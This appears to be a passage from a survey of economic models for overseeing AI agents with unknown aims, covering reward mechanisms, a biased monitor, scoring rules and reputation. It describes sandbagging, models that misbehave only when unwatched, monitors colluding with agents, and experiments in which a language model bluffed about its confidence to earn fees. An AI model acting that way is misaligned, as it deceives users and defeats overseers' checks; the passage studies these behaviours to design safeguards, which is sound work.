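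This no longer holds if the adviser may not have the information. If there is a 50% chance that nobody gave the chatbot the fee schedule, it could be silent because it doesn't know the fee, and her best estimate is only 2.25%. An adviser with a 3% fee can hide it and leave her with an estimate that is too low. She has still reasoned correctly, but the adviser has exploited her uncertainty about what it knows.

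Whether the 3/7 rule is manipulative therefore depends on what the client knows about it. If the bank keeps the rule secret and she believes the adviser is always truthful, she will be certain that the risky fund is better even though the right probability is 50%. Her purchases and every word of the conversation will be the same as if she had known the rule, so an auditor couldn't tell from the transcript whether she knew it. But with the rule secret, the adviser would have no reason to stop at 3 times in 7 and could say "risky" every time.

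## Reward schemes for an agent with unknown aims

A penalty of 2 keeps the fund adviser honest only because the bank knows that a sale is worth 1 to the adviser. If a sale were worth 3, selling the worse fund would still leave the adviser with 3 − 2 = 1. The bank could set a much larger penalty if somebody always checked afterwards which fund was better. Often nobody can check, so the bank sees what the adviser did but not whether it was right. Bergemann and colleagues ask what rewards and permissions can still achieve when the designer knows neither an AI agent's aims nor its abilities.

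### Honesty and obedience

In the model, an agent's *type* consists of the actions it can take, its payoffs, its beliefs about the world, and how much it will learn before it acts. Only the agent knows its type. The designer commits to a mechanism, the agent reports a type, and the mechanism recommends a plan for each thing the agent might learn. The agent then learns something, acts, and receives a reward that can depend on the report and the action.

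A "report" can be any behaviour that affects how the designer later treats the agent, such as a test score, a request for approval or a record from a trial period. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, is misreporting its type. A model can also misreport its type without planning to. If a developer retrains every model it catches misbehaving, the models that remain will tend to be those that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

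Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, an adviser that knows how to trade with borrowed money can deliberately fail a test of that skill, but an adviser without the skill can't pass it. The assumption seems reasonable for a well-designed test, but not for one whose answers have leaked into the training data.

The *revelation principle* narrows the designer's search for a mechanism. Any outcome that some mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by one in which the agent reports its type, receives a recommended plan, and does best by telling the truth and following the plan. Suppose an adviser would deliberately score 60 on the bank's test to get looser limits. The bank could instead ask for its true ability and promise to treat it as though it had scored 60. The adviser then has no reason to lie, because it gets the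 looser limits anyway. This doesn't improve the adviser's behaviour, but if no mechanism that makes honesty and obedience the agent's best choice can achieve a result, no other mechanism can.

When an agent acts as well as reports, a mechanism has to deter it from lying and disobeying together, as well as from doing either on its own. Suppose the bank supervises advisers that pass the borrowing test and doesn't supervise the others, because it thinks they can't borrow. A skilled adviser gets 2 if it passes and trades under supervision, and 1 if it fails on purpose and then trades like an unskilled adviser. So it loses by only lying, and supervision stops it from disobeying after an honest report. But if it fails on purpose and then borrows, it gets 5.

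### Which behaviour rewards can produce

Bergemann and colleagues give an exact test for what a designer can achieve with rewards that depend only on the report and the action. They start with obedience, where an adviser of known type learns which fund is better and is supposed to buy it. Suppose the adviser gains 1 whenever it buys the risky fund. It then gains 1 by disobeying when the safe fund is better and loses 1 by disobeying when the risky fund is better. The gain and loss sum to zero, so a reward of 1 for buying the safe fund removes the temptation to disobey in the first case without creating one in the second, although it leaves the adviser indifferent between the funds.

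An adviser that gains 1 whenever the client gets the *worse* fund can gain 1 by switching funds, whichever fund is better. A reward for buying the safe fund reduces the gain from switching when the safe fund is better and increases it by the same amount when the other fund is better, so no reward based on purchases alone can make this adviser obey.

The general condition is that the gains from acting on the wrong information, added up around any loop of situations, must not exceed zero. Let U_t(a, s) be what an agent of type *t* expects from action *a* after learning *s*, and let a(s) be the action it is supposed to take. For every loop s₁, s₂, …, s_K that returns to s₁, the designer needs

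Σ_k [U_t(a(s_{k+1}), s_k) − U_t(a(s_k), s_k)] ≤ 0.

Honesty requires a similar condition on loops of types. Let G_t(t′) be the most that type *t* can expect after claiming to be type t′, if it then chooses whatever action suits it best. For every loop in which each type can pass for the next, the designer needs

Σ_k [G_{t_k}(t_{k+1}) − G_{t_k}(t_k)] ≤ 0.

Economists call such conditions *cyclical monotonicity*. Here one condition is nested inside the other, because G already includes the agent's best way to disobey after lying.

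An adviser that places orders itself shows how the second condition can fail. The set-up is the earlier cheap-talk example, with θ for the client's best share in the risky fund and losses again equal to squared distances, except that the adviser now chooses the share invested, *a*. It knows θ and wants to invest θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The bank never learns θ, but it can charge the adviser 2b̂ for each unit of the share it invests, where b̂ is the bias the adviser has reported. The adviser's payoff is then

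−(a − θ − b)² − 2b̂a = −(a − θ − (b − b̂))² + terms that don't depend on *a*,

so it invests θ + (b − b̂). If it has reported truthfully, it invests exactly θ.

It is difficult to get the adviser to report its bias truthfully. Suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.3, and nothing limits the share. An adviser with a bias of 0.3 expects a payoff of −0.39 if it admits this and −0.15 if it claims 0.1, so it needs a bonus of at least 0.24 to be honest. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 expects −0.11 if it is honest and −0.27 if it claims 0.3, so any bonus above 0.16 for reporting 0.3 will make it lie. No bonus works for both, because their gains from lying without a bonus sum to 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, which is above zero.

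### When asking helps

Reports are more useful when an adviser's ability is informative about its bias. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be weak, able to invest at most 95% of the client's savings, or strong, able to invest all of them. The bank can also cap the share invested. If the adviser's bias *b* is known and is at most one half, the best cap is 1 − *b*. A lower cap would too often stop the adviser from investing enough, and a higher one would too often let it invest too much.

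If the strong adviser is less biased than the weak one, with a bias of 0.1 rather than 0.3, the bank would like to cap the strong one at 0.9 and the weak one at 0.7. It can do this by testing their ability. The weak adviser can't pass, and the strong one has no reason to fail on purpose, because failing brings a tighter cap. The bank does as well as if it knew each adviser's bias.

If the strong adviser is *more* biased, it should ideally get the tighter cap, so it deliberately fails the test to get the looser one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the test is then useless. The bank does best to set one cap for everyone, at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, which is about 0.78 here.

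| Policy when the strong adviser is more biased | Client's average loss |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.040 |
| Caps based on a test that the strong adviser fails on purpose | 0.036 |
| One cap for both | 0.033 |
| The right cap for each, if the bank knew the biases | 0.031 |

This is futile only if permissions are the bank's only tool. The loop condition implies that the bank could do better by also rewarding the test score. A bonus worth just over 0.05 to the strong adviser would make up for its tighter cap, and the weak adviser couldn't claim it. A developer might be able to give such a reward during training, but it is less clear what would count as a bonus for a model already in use.

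When advisers differ only in their aims, the client has no differences in ability to test for. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single cap then does at least as well as any menu of permitted shares, provided no possible bias is above the cap. This also means that a more predictable adviser isn't always better for the client. With an average bias of 0.2, she loses 0.029 if the bias is certain and 0.033 if it could be either 0.1 or 0.3. But with an average of 0.4, she loses 0.075 if the bias is certain and 0.073 if it could be either 0.3 or 0.5. Uncertainty helps in the second case because the cap limits the damage from the more biased adviser, while the less biased one still makes good use of its freedom.

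### A monitor with a bias of its own

The adviser won't reveal its bias for nothing, so the bank might ask another system that can see it. Bergemann and colleagues add a weaker AI, the *monitor*, which can't do the adviser's job and never learns θ, but observes the bias, perhaps by reading the adviser's written reasoning. However, the monitor is also biased and wants the adviser to invest θ + *w*.

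Giving the monitor more control helps the client only if its bias is small enough compared with the adviser's. With an adviser bias of 0.3 and a monitor bias of 0.1, their formulas give:

| What the monitor controls | Client's loss |
|---|---|
| Whether the adviser acts or the client invests half | 0.090 |
| Which shares the adviser may choose | 0.063 |
| The adviser's reward, without restriction | 0.010 |

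In the first row, the monitor lets the adviser act, although the client would lose only 0.083 by investing half. In the last row, the monitor reports a bias of 0.2 instead of 0.3, which leaves the adviser with exactly the bias the monitor wants. The order would be different if the adviser were unbiased, because the client would lose nothing if the monitor could only approve or reject, and 0.010 if it could set any reward.

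Their Proposition 10 removes this remaining loss by restricting the monitor to a particular menu of rewards. The monitor reports the adviser's bias as b̂, and the adviser pays 2b̂a for any share between 0 and 1. The mechanism also permits two extreme actions, ā and 1 − ā. With ā = 1.8, these mean borrowing to invest 180% of the client's savings, or betting against the fund with 80% of them. Everything else is forbidden. The rewards for the extreme actions are

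(ā − 1)² − 2āb̂ for ā, and (ā − 1)² − 2(1 − ā)b̂ for 1 − ā.

These amounts make the adviser take an extreme action only if the monitor has misreported. Suppose the client's best share is 0.95, so an adviser with a bias of 0.3 would like to invest 1.25. If the monitor reports truthfully, the adviser gets −0.66 from investing 0.95 and −0.74 from the upper extreme, so it invests 0.95, as the client wants. If the monitor reports 0.2, the adviser gets −0.46 from its best ordinary option, investing everything, and −0.38 from the upper extreme, so it borrows.

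The monitor doesn't know θ when it reports, so it has to consider the average. If it tells the truth, the adviser invests θ, which is always 0.1 less than the monitor wants, and the monitor loses 0.1² = 0.01. If it reports 0.2, the adviser invests what the monitor wants as long as θ is below 0.9, and 1.8 whenever θ is higher. The monitor's average loss is then

∫ (1.8 − θ − 0.1)² dθ from 0.9 to 1 = (0.8³ − 0.7³)/3 ≈ 0.056.

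| Reported bias | What the adviser does | Monitor's loss | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (true) | Invests θ | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.29 | Invests θ + 0.01, or 1.8 if θ is above 0.99 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 0.20 | Invests θ + 0.1, or 1.8 if θ is above 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 0.40 | Invests θ − 0.1, or −0.8 if θ is below 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.081 |

Without the extreme actions, reporting 0.2 would lower the monitor's payoff by only about 0.0003, so it would lie. The upper extreme deters it from understating the bias, and the lower one from overstating it. Even a small lie doesn't benefit the monitor, because the chance of an order to take an extreme action grows in proportion to the lie, and each such order greatly reduces its payoff.

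The bank doesn't have to know the monitor's bias, only a limit on its size, w̄. The extreme action must satisfy

ā > 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄).

A limit of 0.1 requires an extreme above 1.56, so 1.8 is enough. If the monitor's bias could be as large as 0.5, the bank would have to be willing to let the adviser invest more than 260% of the client's savings.

### What the result guarantees

By Proposition 10, the truthful report is the monitor's only best choice for every monitor bias within the limit and every possible adviser bias. The adviser's only best action is then θ, except in cases that have zero probability. The client therefore loses nothing, and neither extreme order ever takes place.

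This requires a monitor that sees the adviser's bias exactly. If it mistakes 0.3 for 0.2 and reports that honestly, it sets off the same extreme orders as a lie. The monitor must also dislike those orders, and one that cared only about being asked again, or that had made a deal with the adviser, might not. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the client more than the lie alone. She would lose 0.081 under the menu, compared with about 0.01 if the monitor's false report of 0.2 went unpunished. A bank that cared about her would therefore be tempted to cancel the order, and a monitor that expected the bank to cancel would lie.

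More fundamentally, the result concerns only reports and actions inside the mechanism. The client receives no messages and makes no choices, and her payoff and best share are fixed before the adviser does anything. If the adviser spent a month persuading her to want 70% in the risky fund instead of 40%, 70% would count as her best share in the model, and no loss would be recorded. The mechanism also doesn't stop the adviser from giving her a false account of what it bought. It limits agency loss for a person whose preferences the agent can't affect, but it doesn't put a bound on manipulation.

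### Relying less on the agent's incentives

A person who cannot set the agent's rewards can still limit the harm by controlling what the agent can influence, or how strongly she reacts to its advice. *Friend or Foe* and *Robust Trust* take these two approaches. Neither requires a description of what a misaligned agent wants, because both are designed for the worst it could do.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a hospital that knows what share of its patients need a risky treatment. The hospital can show an AI system additional facts about patients and ask which facts predict that need. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The AI may lie about the pattern, but its account must agree with the statistics the hospital already has.

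Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the hospital shows the AI only a fact that is true of 10% of patients. At best, all of that 10% need treatment, the AI says so, and the average payoff is 0.1. At worst, none of them need it, the AI says they do, and the average payoff is −0.1. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because the hospital would have to believe that at least half of that group needed treatment, which is 45% of all patients and more than the known 30%. The hospital has limited mistreatment to 10% of patients without knowing anything about the AI's aims.

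This protection is weaker when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If 40% need treatment, a fact might split patients into a group of 40% who all need it and a group of 60% who don't. But a misaligned AI could claim that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. That claim would still match the overall figure of 40%, and the hospital would treat the 60% who don't need it.

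| Fact shown to the AI | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the probability of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that splits patients 40/60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| One true of just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

These are extreme cases, since the best case assumes that the fact predicts need perfectly as well as that the AI is honest.

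In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how a listener should respond to an adviser that may not be truthful. With a known probability α, the adviser truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it might say anything, and the listener plans for the message that would hurt her most. Dworczak and Smolin prove that her best response is to use a *trust region*, accepting reported probabilities within a certain range and treating more extreme ones as if they were at the edge.

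The client choosing between two funds should either follow the adviser fully or ignore it. If she follows an adviser that knows which fund is better, she is certain to get the better fund only when the adviser is aligned, so her guaranteed payoff is α. If she ignores it, she gets 0.7. She should therefore follow it only if α is above 0.7.

If she can split her savings, she can make use of less reliable advice. Suppose the ideal share in the risky fund is 1 if that fund is better and 0 if it isn't, and her loss is again the squared distance. Her best share is then equal to her probability that the risky fund is better. To be safe, she assumes that a misaligned adviser always names the wrong fund. If her prior is 0.3 and α is 0.8, she should treat "the risky fund is certainly better" as a probability of

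0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

and "the safe fund is certainly better" as a probability of about 0.10 for the risky one. As α falls to one half, both figures move to 0.3 and she ignores the adviser. With more than two possible states of the world, advice can help at much lower levels of trust, in some cases at one in ten when there are ten states.

This policy has a practical advantage over a reward scheme because the client needn't commit to anything. Her response to each message is already the best one, given what a worst-case adviser would do. The policy also comes closer to a bound on manipulation, because it limits how far a false message can change her decision. But she has to know α, and a persuasive adviser might influence her estimate of it. If flattery raised that estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, the same claim of certainty would move her from 0.3 to 0.79 instead of 0.39.

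Both approaches suggest deciding task by task how much to rely on an AI system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that when an agent's values differ from a person's, handing over every decision requires nearly perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds of decision can make sense even with moderate misalignment if the agent knows sufficiently more than the person does. In the investment example, the client does better by leaving the choice to a fully informed adviser than by investing half her savings if the adviser's bias is 0.1, but not if it is 0.3.

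### Rewards over time

In all these models the agent acts once. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends Bergemann and colleagues' framework to an agent that reports and acts repeatedly, and whose type may change. The bank can then reward good behaviour today with future permissions. Tian proves a dynamic version of the revelation principle, in which the agent's prospects after each report and action must make it worthwhile to report honestly and obey.

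For example, an honest adviser that gains 1 from each risky sale expects 0.3 a year, because the risky fund is better 30% of the time. If it values each year at 90% of the year before, its future from next year onwards is worth 2.7. Selling the risky fund today when it is the worse one gains the adviser 1. If the bank would stop it from trading after catching it, honesty is better when the chance of getting caught is above 1/2.7, or about 37%. But if the adviser values each year at only half the year before, perhaps because its developer may soon replace it, its future is worth 0.3, and even certain detection won't deter it from selling the worse fund.

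Tian distinguishes *verification*, which limits what an agent can claim about itself, from *monitoring*, which produces evidence about what it has done. Better monitoring gives the bank more options, but revealing everything it finds isn't always best. An adviser that learned which orders the bank could check might make its bad sales only on orders the bank couldn't check.

Tian also separates the losses from controlling such an agent into those caused by its private information, by limits on what it can claim, and by actions the designer can't see. In an example where the agent's initial private information gradually becomes less relevant, the loss from private information shrinks over time, but the loss from hidden actions may not. This is a reason to expand an AI system's autonomy in stages, though not necessarily at every stage.

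All of this assumes that the designer keeps to the original plan, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that a real designer may revise the mechanism after seeing how the agent behaves. If an adviser expects the bank to tighten its limits as soon as the adviser reveals a large bias, it has a reason to hide that bias from the start.

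## Scoring and reputation when the agent gains from the decision

In Bergemann and colleagues' schemes, an agent's rewards depend only on what it reports and does. If somebody can later see how an investment turned out, the bank can also reward its adviser for accurate forecasts. The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment that is highest on average when the forecaster reports the probability it actually believes, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome.

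### Paying for accuracy

Suppose the adviser reports a probability *r* that the risky fund will do better than the safe one. A year later the bank charges it *k*(*r* − ω)², where ω is 1 if the risky fund did better and 0 if it didn't, and *k* sets the scale of the charge. This is the quadratic score, or *Brier score*. If the adviser's true probability is *p*, it expects to pay

*k*[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *k*(*r* − *p*)² + *kp*(1 − *p*).

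The agent's report affects only the first term, which is zero when *r* = *p*. With *k* = 1 and a true probability of 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 0.5.

This works only if the adviser cares about nothing but the score. It also requires that nobody involved can influence the event, an assumption that McCarthy stated in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

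### A stake in the decision

Now suppose the client buys the risky fund if the adviser reports at least 0.5, and the adviser gains *B* when she does. If its true probability is below the threshold *t*, it can report honestly and lose the sale, or report *t* and pay an extra *k*(*t* − *p*)² on average. It does better to inflate if

*B* > *k*(*t* − *p*)²,

which holds for every *p* within √(*B*/*k*) of the threshold.

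With *B* = 0.04, *k* = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, that distance is 0.2, so the adviser reports every true probability between 0.3 and 0.5 as 0.5. (At exactly 0.3 it is indifferent.) The stake is only 4% of the largest possible charge, but it distorts reports across a fifth of the probability scale. Because of the square root, halving this range requires a charge four times as large.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that the client can sometimes still get the right decisions by raising her threshold. If she buys only at a reported 0.7 or more, an adviser whose true probability is between 0.5 and 0.7 reports 0.7, while one below 0.5 would lose more by lying than the sale would bring in. She then buys the risky fund exactly when she should, although many of the forecasts are false. To set the threshold, she has to know the stake, which must be the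 same for every sale. It must also be no more than a quarter of *k*, because a larger stake would need a threshold above 1. Finally, she must keep refusing at a reported 0.6, even though the fund then looks worth buying.

She could try to catch the inflation by comparing forecasts with results, but this takes a lot of data. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 results are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.2 with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. Detecting an exaggeration of 0.05 takes about 2,400 results.

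### Offsetting the stake or randomising the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules for an expert with a direct interest in the decision. In the fund case, the bank can charge the adviser 0.04 whenever the client buys the risky fund. This cancels the adviser's gain from the sale, so only the score matters and the adviser again does best by reporting honestly.

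The bank has to know the adviser's stake to set the charge correctly, as it does with a penalty for selling the worse fund. If a sale is really worth 0.09 to the adviser, it still inflates any probability within about 0.22 of the threshold. If the adviser has no stake, the charge gives it a reason to avoid sales, and it reports true probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7 as just under 0.5. If nobody knows an AI system's aims, such a charge could therefore create a bias where there was none.

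Even an adviser with no stake may lie if the client's choice determines which forecast the bank can check. Suppose the client has two business plans, with 0.6 and 0.1 chances of success. She tries the one with the better forecast, and nobody learns how the other would have done. If the adviser is honest, she tries the first plan, and the adviser's expected charge is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it says the first plan is hopeless, she tries the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected charge is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

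Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honesty strictly best when the client always follows the better forecast. Chen and colleagues found a solution in 2014, as Lovén and colleagues recount. The client commits to giving every option some chance, and the bank divides each charge by the probability of the choice she made. For example, she could try the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the bank would multiply the charge by ten whenever she tried the less likely plan. The probability of trying a plan then cancels out of its expected charge, so the adviser can't gain by steering her.

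But one time in ten she has to start the business she believes is worse, which lowers her average chance of success by 0.05. She could do this one time in a hundred instead, but the charge would then have to be a hundred times as large. She also has to keep the commitment after hearing an honest forecast, when she has no other reason to.

Randomising the decision also does little to counter an outside stake. If the fund client buys 90% of the time after a report of at least 0.5 and 10% of the time after a lower one, inflating a forecast to 0.5 still raises the chance of a sale by 80 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.032 to the adviser, so the band of inflated forecasts shrinks only from 0.20 to 0.18.

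### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect the event they describe. Suppose the adviser forecasts whether a client will keep to a savings plan, and the forecast affects her confidence. If it reports a probability of *q*, she keeps to the plan with probability 0.2 + 0.6*q*. The only self-consistent report is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| Report | Her actual chance of success | Adviser's expected charge |
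|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The expected charge for any report is 0.2 + 0.2*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at 0.5, the only accurate report. The adviser can lower the charge by making her more predictable, and the score is the same whether the adviser encourages her to succeed or discourages her until she fails. The rule was meant to reward honesty, but it gives the adviser an instrumental control incentive on her confidence.

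*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) finds that the best-scoring report generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs after making it. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to one that does match. This is impossible with more than two possible outcomes.

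Getting close can require an extreme rule, even for a yes-or-no event. One proper rule for the savings example pays e^(λ*q*)(1/λ + 1 − *q*) if she succeeds and e^(λ*q*)(1/λ − *q*) if she fails. The adviser's best report is then 0.5 + 1.5/λ, or 0.55 when λ is 30. But at that setting, the reward for accuracy is about ten trillion times stronger for reports near 1 than for reports near 0.

Changing how the system learns may be more practical. Suppose each round of training treats the latest success rate as fixed, even though the forecast helped to cause it. A system that starts by reporting 1 sees 80% of clients succeed, so it reports 0.8. It then sees 68% succeed, reports 0.68, and gradually approaches 0.5. A report is *performatively stable* if it is the best report when the forecaster takes the outcome's probability as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this standard leads to self-consistent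 reports. But a self-consistent forecast can still do harm. If a bank will collapse whenever its customers expect it to, forecasts of certain collapse and certain survival are both self-consistent.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests a different solution. The client asks two forecasters what would happen under each option open to her, and each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the other's. If both know the same facts and report them honestly, their scores cancel whichever option she chooses, so neither gains by steering her towards the more predictable one. Hudson proves that this competition has to be zero-sum to work. The client can then always take the best option without randomising. In toy experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes. The training also stopped models that had already learned to do so, faster and more fully than removing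 the incentive did. However, the method cancels only the scores, so if both forecasters earn a commission on the same fund, both still gain from the sale.

### The credibility trilemma

Developers face the stake problem when an AI agent has to report its confidence before acting. A coding agent might have to report at least 90% confidence that a change is correct before making it without asking. If its training also rewards finishing tasks without help, it has a stake in reporting confidence that high.

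Lovén and colleagues prove that such an agent can't fully achieve three goals at once: *helpfulness* (choosing the most valuable action), *calibration* (reporting its true probability of success) and *autonomy* (always getting approval). With a fixed threshold, it can achieve any two:

| Goal given up | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Chooses the best action, reports honestly and sometimes has to wait for permission |
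| Calibration | Chooses the best action and exaggerates its confidence when necessary |
| Helpfulness | Chooses a less valuable action that it can honestly report as safe enough |

The proof assumes that on some tasks the best action has a true probability of success below the threshold. If the agent reports that probability honestly, the human doesn't approve the action, so the three goals can't all be met. The last row of the table also requires a safer action to exist. The agent knows the true probability of success but the human doesn't, and she fixes the approval rule in advance.

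The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions. A threshold is meant to stop an agent from acting alone when it isn't sure enough, so even an honest agent should sometimes have to wait. The inflation band is the more useful result because it predicts which forecasts will be false and by how much.

An agent can be calibrated on average while misreporting its chance of success on every task. Suppose half its tasks have a 0.9 chance of success and half have a 0.5 chance. If it always reports 0.7, it succeeds on 70% of its tasks and passes an ordinary calibration audit. If approval requires a report of at least 0.7, it also gets every task approved, including those with a 0.5 chance. Lovén and colleagues therefore require each report to match the chance of success for that particular task.

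Two proposals aim to keep reports honest. A separate system with no stake in approval could report the confidence, but it would need to know the acting system's chance of success. Alternatively, someone could require the agent to report honestly and give the uncertain tasks to a competent person. This second approach assumes that honesty can be enforced, which is much of what the scoring rule was meant to achieve.

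They also ran an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It answered 100 questions up to 32 times each, and they measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its own words. When a program selected one answer to each question purely for the quadratic score, the average loss halved compared with taking a single answer. Adding a large bonus for clearing the threshold made the loss 41% worse than that. With a threshold of 0.7, on questions the model usually couldn't answer that reliably, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Two other small models gave similar results.

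This shows what the payoff formula rewards, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would learn to exaggerate, because the program made the selection with access to the right answers. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training has the same effect. With a sharp threshold of 0.5, an agent whose true probability is 0.35 gains nothing by reporting 0.36, so training that tests only small changes might leave it honest.

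### When reputation is the only penalty

Most users can't fine an AI system for a bad forecast, but they can stop using it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies whether that is enough to keep the system's reports honest.

A user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 to try. The task is either easy for the agent, with a 0.85 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.15 chance. The agent observes which it is, but the user sees only the agent's report of high or low confidence. Hiring the agent is better for her if its chance of success is above 0.6, so with full information she would delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself.

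The game has two rounds. The agent is either honest or strategic, and a strategic agent wants only its fees, which the principal pays whether or not it succeeds. The agent also has either high ability, in which case it finds 80% of tasks easy, or low ability, in which case it finds 20% easy. The principal doesn't know which type she has, and she sees the agent's result only if she hires it. She updates her beliefs correctly but considers only the current round when deciding whether to hire.

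Honest reporting by every agent isn't an equilibrium. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would assume that any task reported with high confidence was easy. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she would blame a failure on bad luck and trust the agent just as much. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without losing her trust, which is the only penalty for misreporting.

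Her suspicion creates only a limited penalty. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or less able. Even if every strategic agent always reports high confidence, she still estimates a 62% chance of success after a high report, so she hires the agent. If it then fails, her belief that it is honest drops from 50% to 13% and she won't hire it again. If she had started 90% sure of both its honesty and its ability, the same failure would lower her belief in its honesty only to 75%, and she would keep hiring it.

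| Her trust in the agent | When she stops hiring it | What a strategic agent does with hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Not after one failure | Always bluffs |
| Fragile | After a failure | Always bluffs if this round's fee has more than 46% of the weight, otherwise sometimes |
| Exposed | After any high report, even if it succeeds | Always bluffs if this round's fee has more than 50% of the weight, otherwise sometimes |

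The changes in her trust shown in the table are calculated on the assumption that strategic agents always report high confidence. The 46% figure comes from comparing this round's fee with the next one. An agent that bluffs earns this round's fee, but with probability 0.85 the bluff fails and the agent loses the next fee. If the agent puts weight δ on this round and 1 − δ on the next, bluffing is better when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ > 0.46.

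An agent that cares more about the next round still bluffs sometimes. If it never did, the principal would excuse its failures, and bluffing would again carry no risk to its reputation. Admitting that a task is hard also makes the agent look less able. When the principal's beliefs are at 50%, a patient strategic agent balances these pressures by bluffing on about 65% of hard tasks. Reputation therefore reduces bluffing only when the principal's trust is fragile enough for one failure to matter. Greater trust can lead to more bluffing.

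A strategic agent can also report low confidence to hide that a task is easy, but in equilibrium this happens only if the user thinks most agents are strategic. The model has only two rounds, and a strategic agent has no reason to protect its reputation in the last one. Arghal and colleagues treat the second round as a stand-in for the rest of a longer relationship. This keeps the trade-off between present and future fees, but a user who could learn over many rounds might discipline the agent better.

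### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play the agent. They told it whether its true chance of success was 0.85 or 0.15, so it couldn't exaggerate by mistake. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs about its honesty and ability and the weight on the first round's fee. The model made the first-round decision 20 times for each kind of task in each combination, and 3,999 of the 4,000 answers were usable.

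It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones, which it knew it would probably fail. This table compares its bluffing rates on hard tasks with the equilibrium:

| User's trust | Weight on first fee: 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
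| Fragile, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too low to hire it, model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The model bluffed more when the first fee mattered most, but it also bluffed when its reputation was safe. The researchers asked it what it expected to earn from each report, and its answers help explain the bluffing. When the user was certain to hire it after a high report, it put the probability of being hired at 68% on average. When the next fee was also certain, it expected to earn less than half of that fee. Its choices made sense given these mistaken expectations, because when it expected one report to pay more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time.

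The averages match closely in the fragile cases partly by coincidence. The equilibrium rate ranges from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. The model also bluffed on nearly half the hard tasks when the user wouldn't have hired it whatever it said. It may have been following a loose idea of how a strategic agent behaves as much as responding to its incentives.

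The instructions would encourage that. They told the model that it was strategic, that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% rate therefore applies to a model told to pursue fees, and is little evidence of how readily it would exaggerate unprompted. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording, ranging from 62% to 86% in four other versions.

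In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once when simply asked and once inside the game:

| | Simply asked | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were correct | 73% | 67% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 19 points |
| Extra confidence when right | 29 points | 14 points |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from more wrong answers rather than higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain the fall in accuracy. The last row is stronger evidence that the model's reporting changed, because its stated confidence became a much poorer guide to which answers were right. Running the same game with the model told that it was an honest agent would help separate the effect of the incentive from that of the longer, more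 complicated prompt.

### What the bluffing costs

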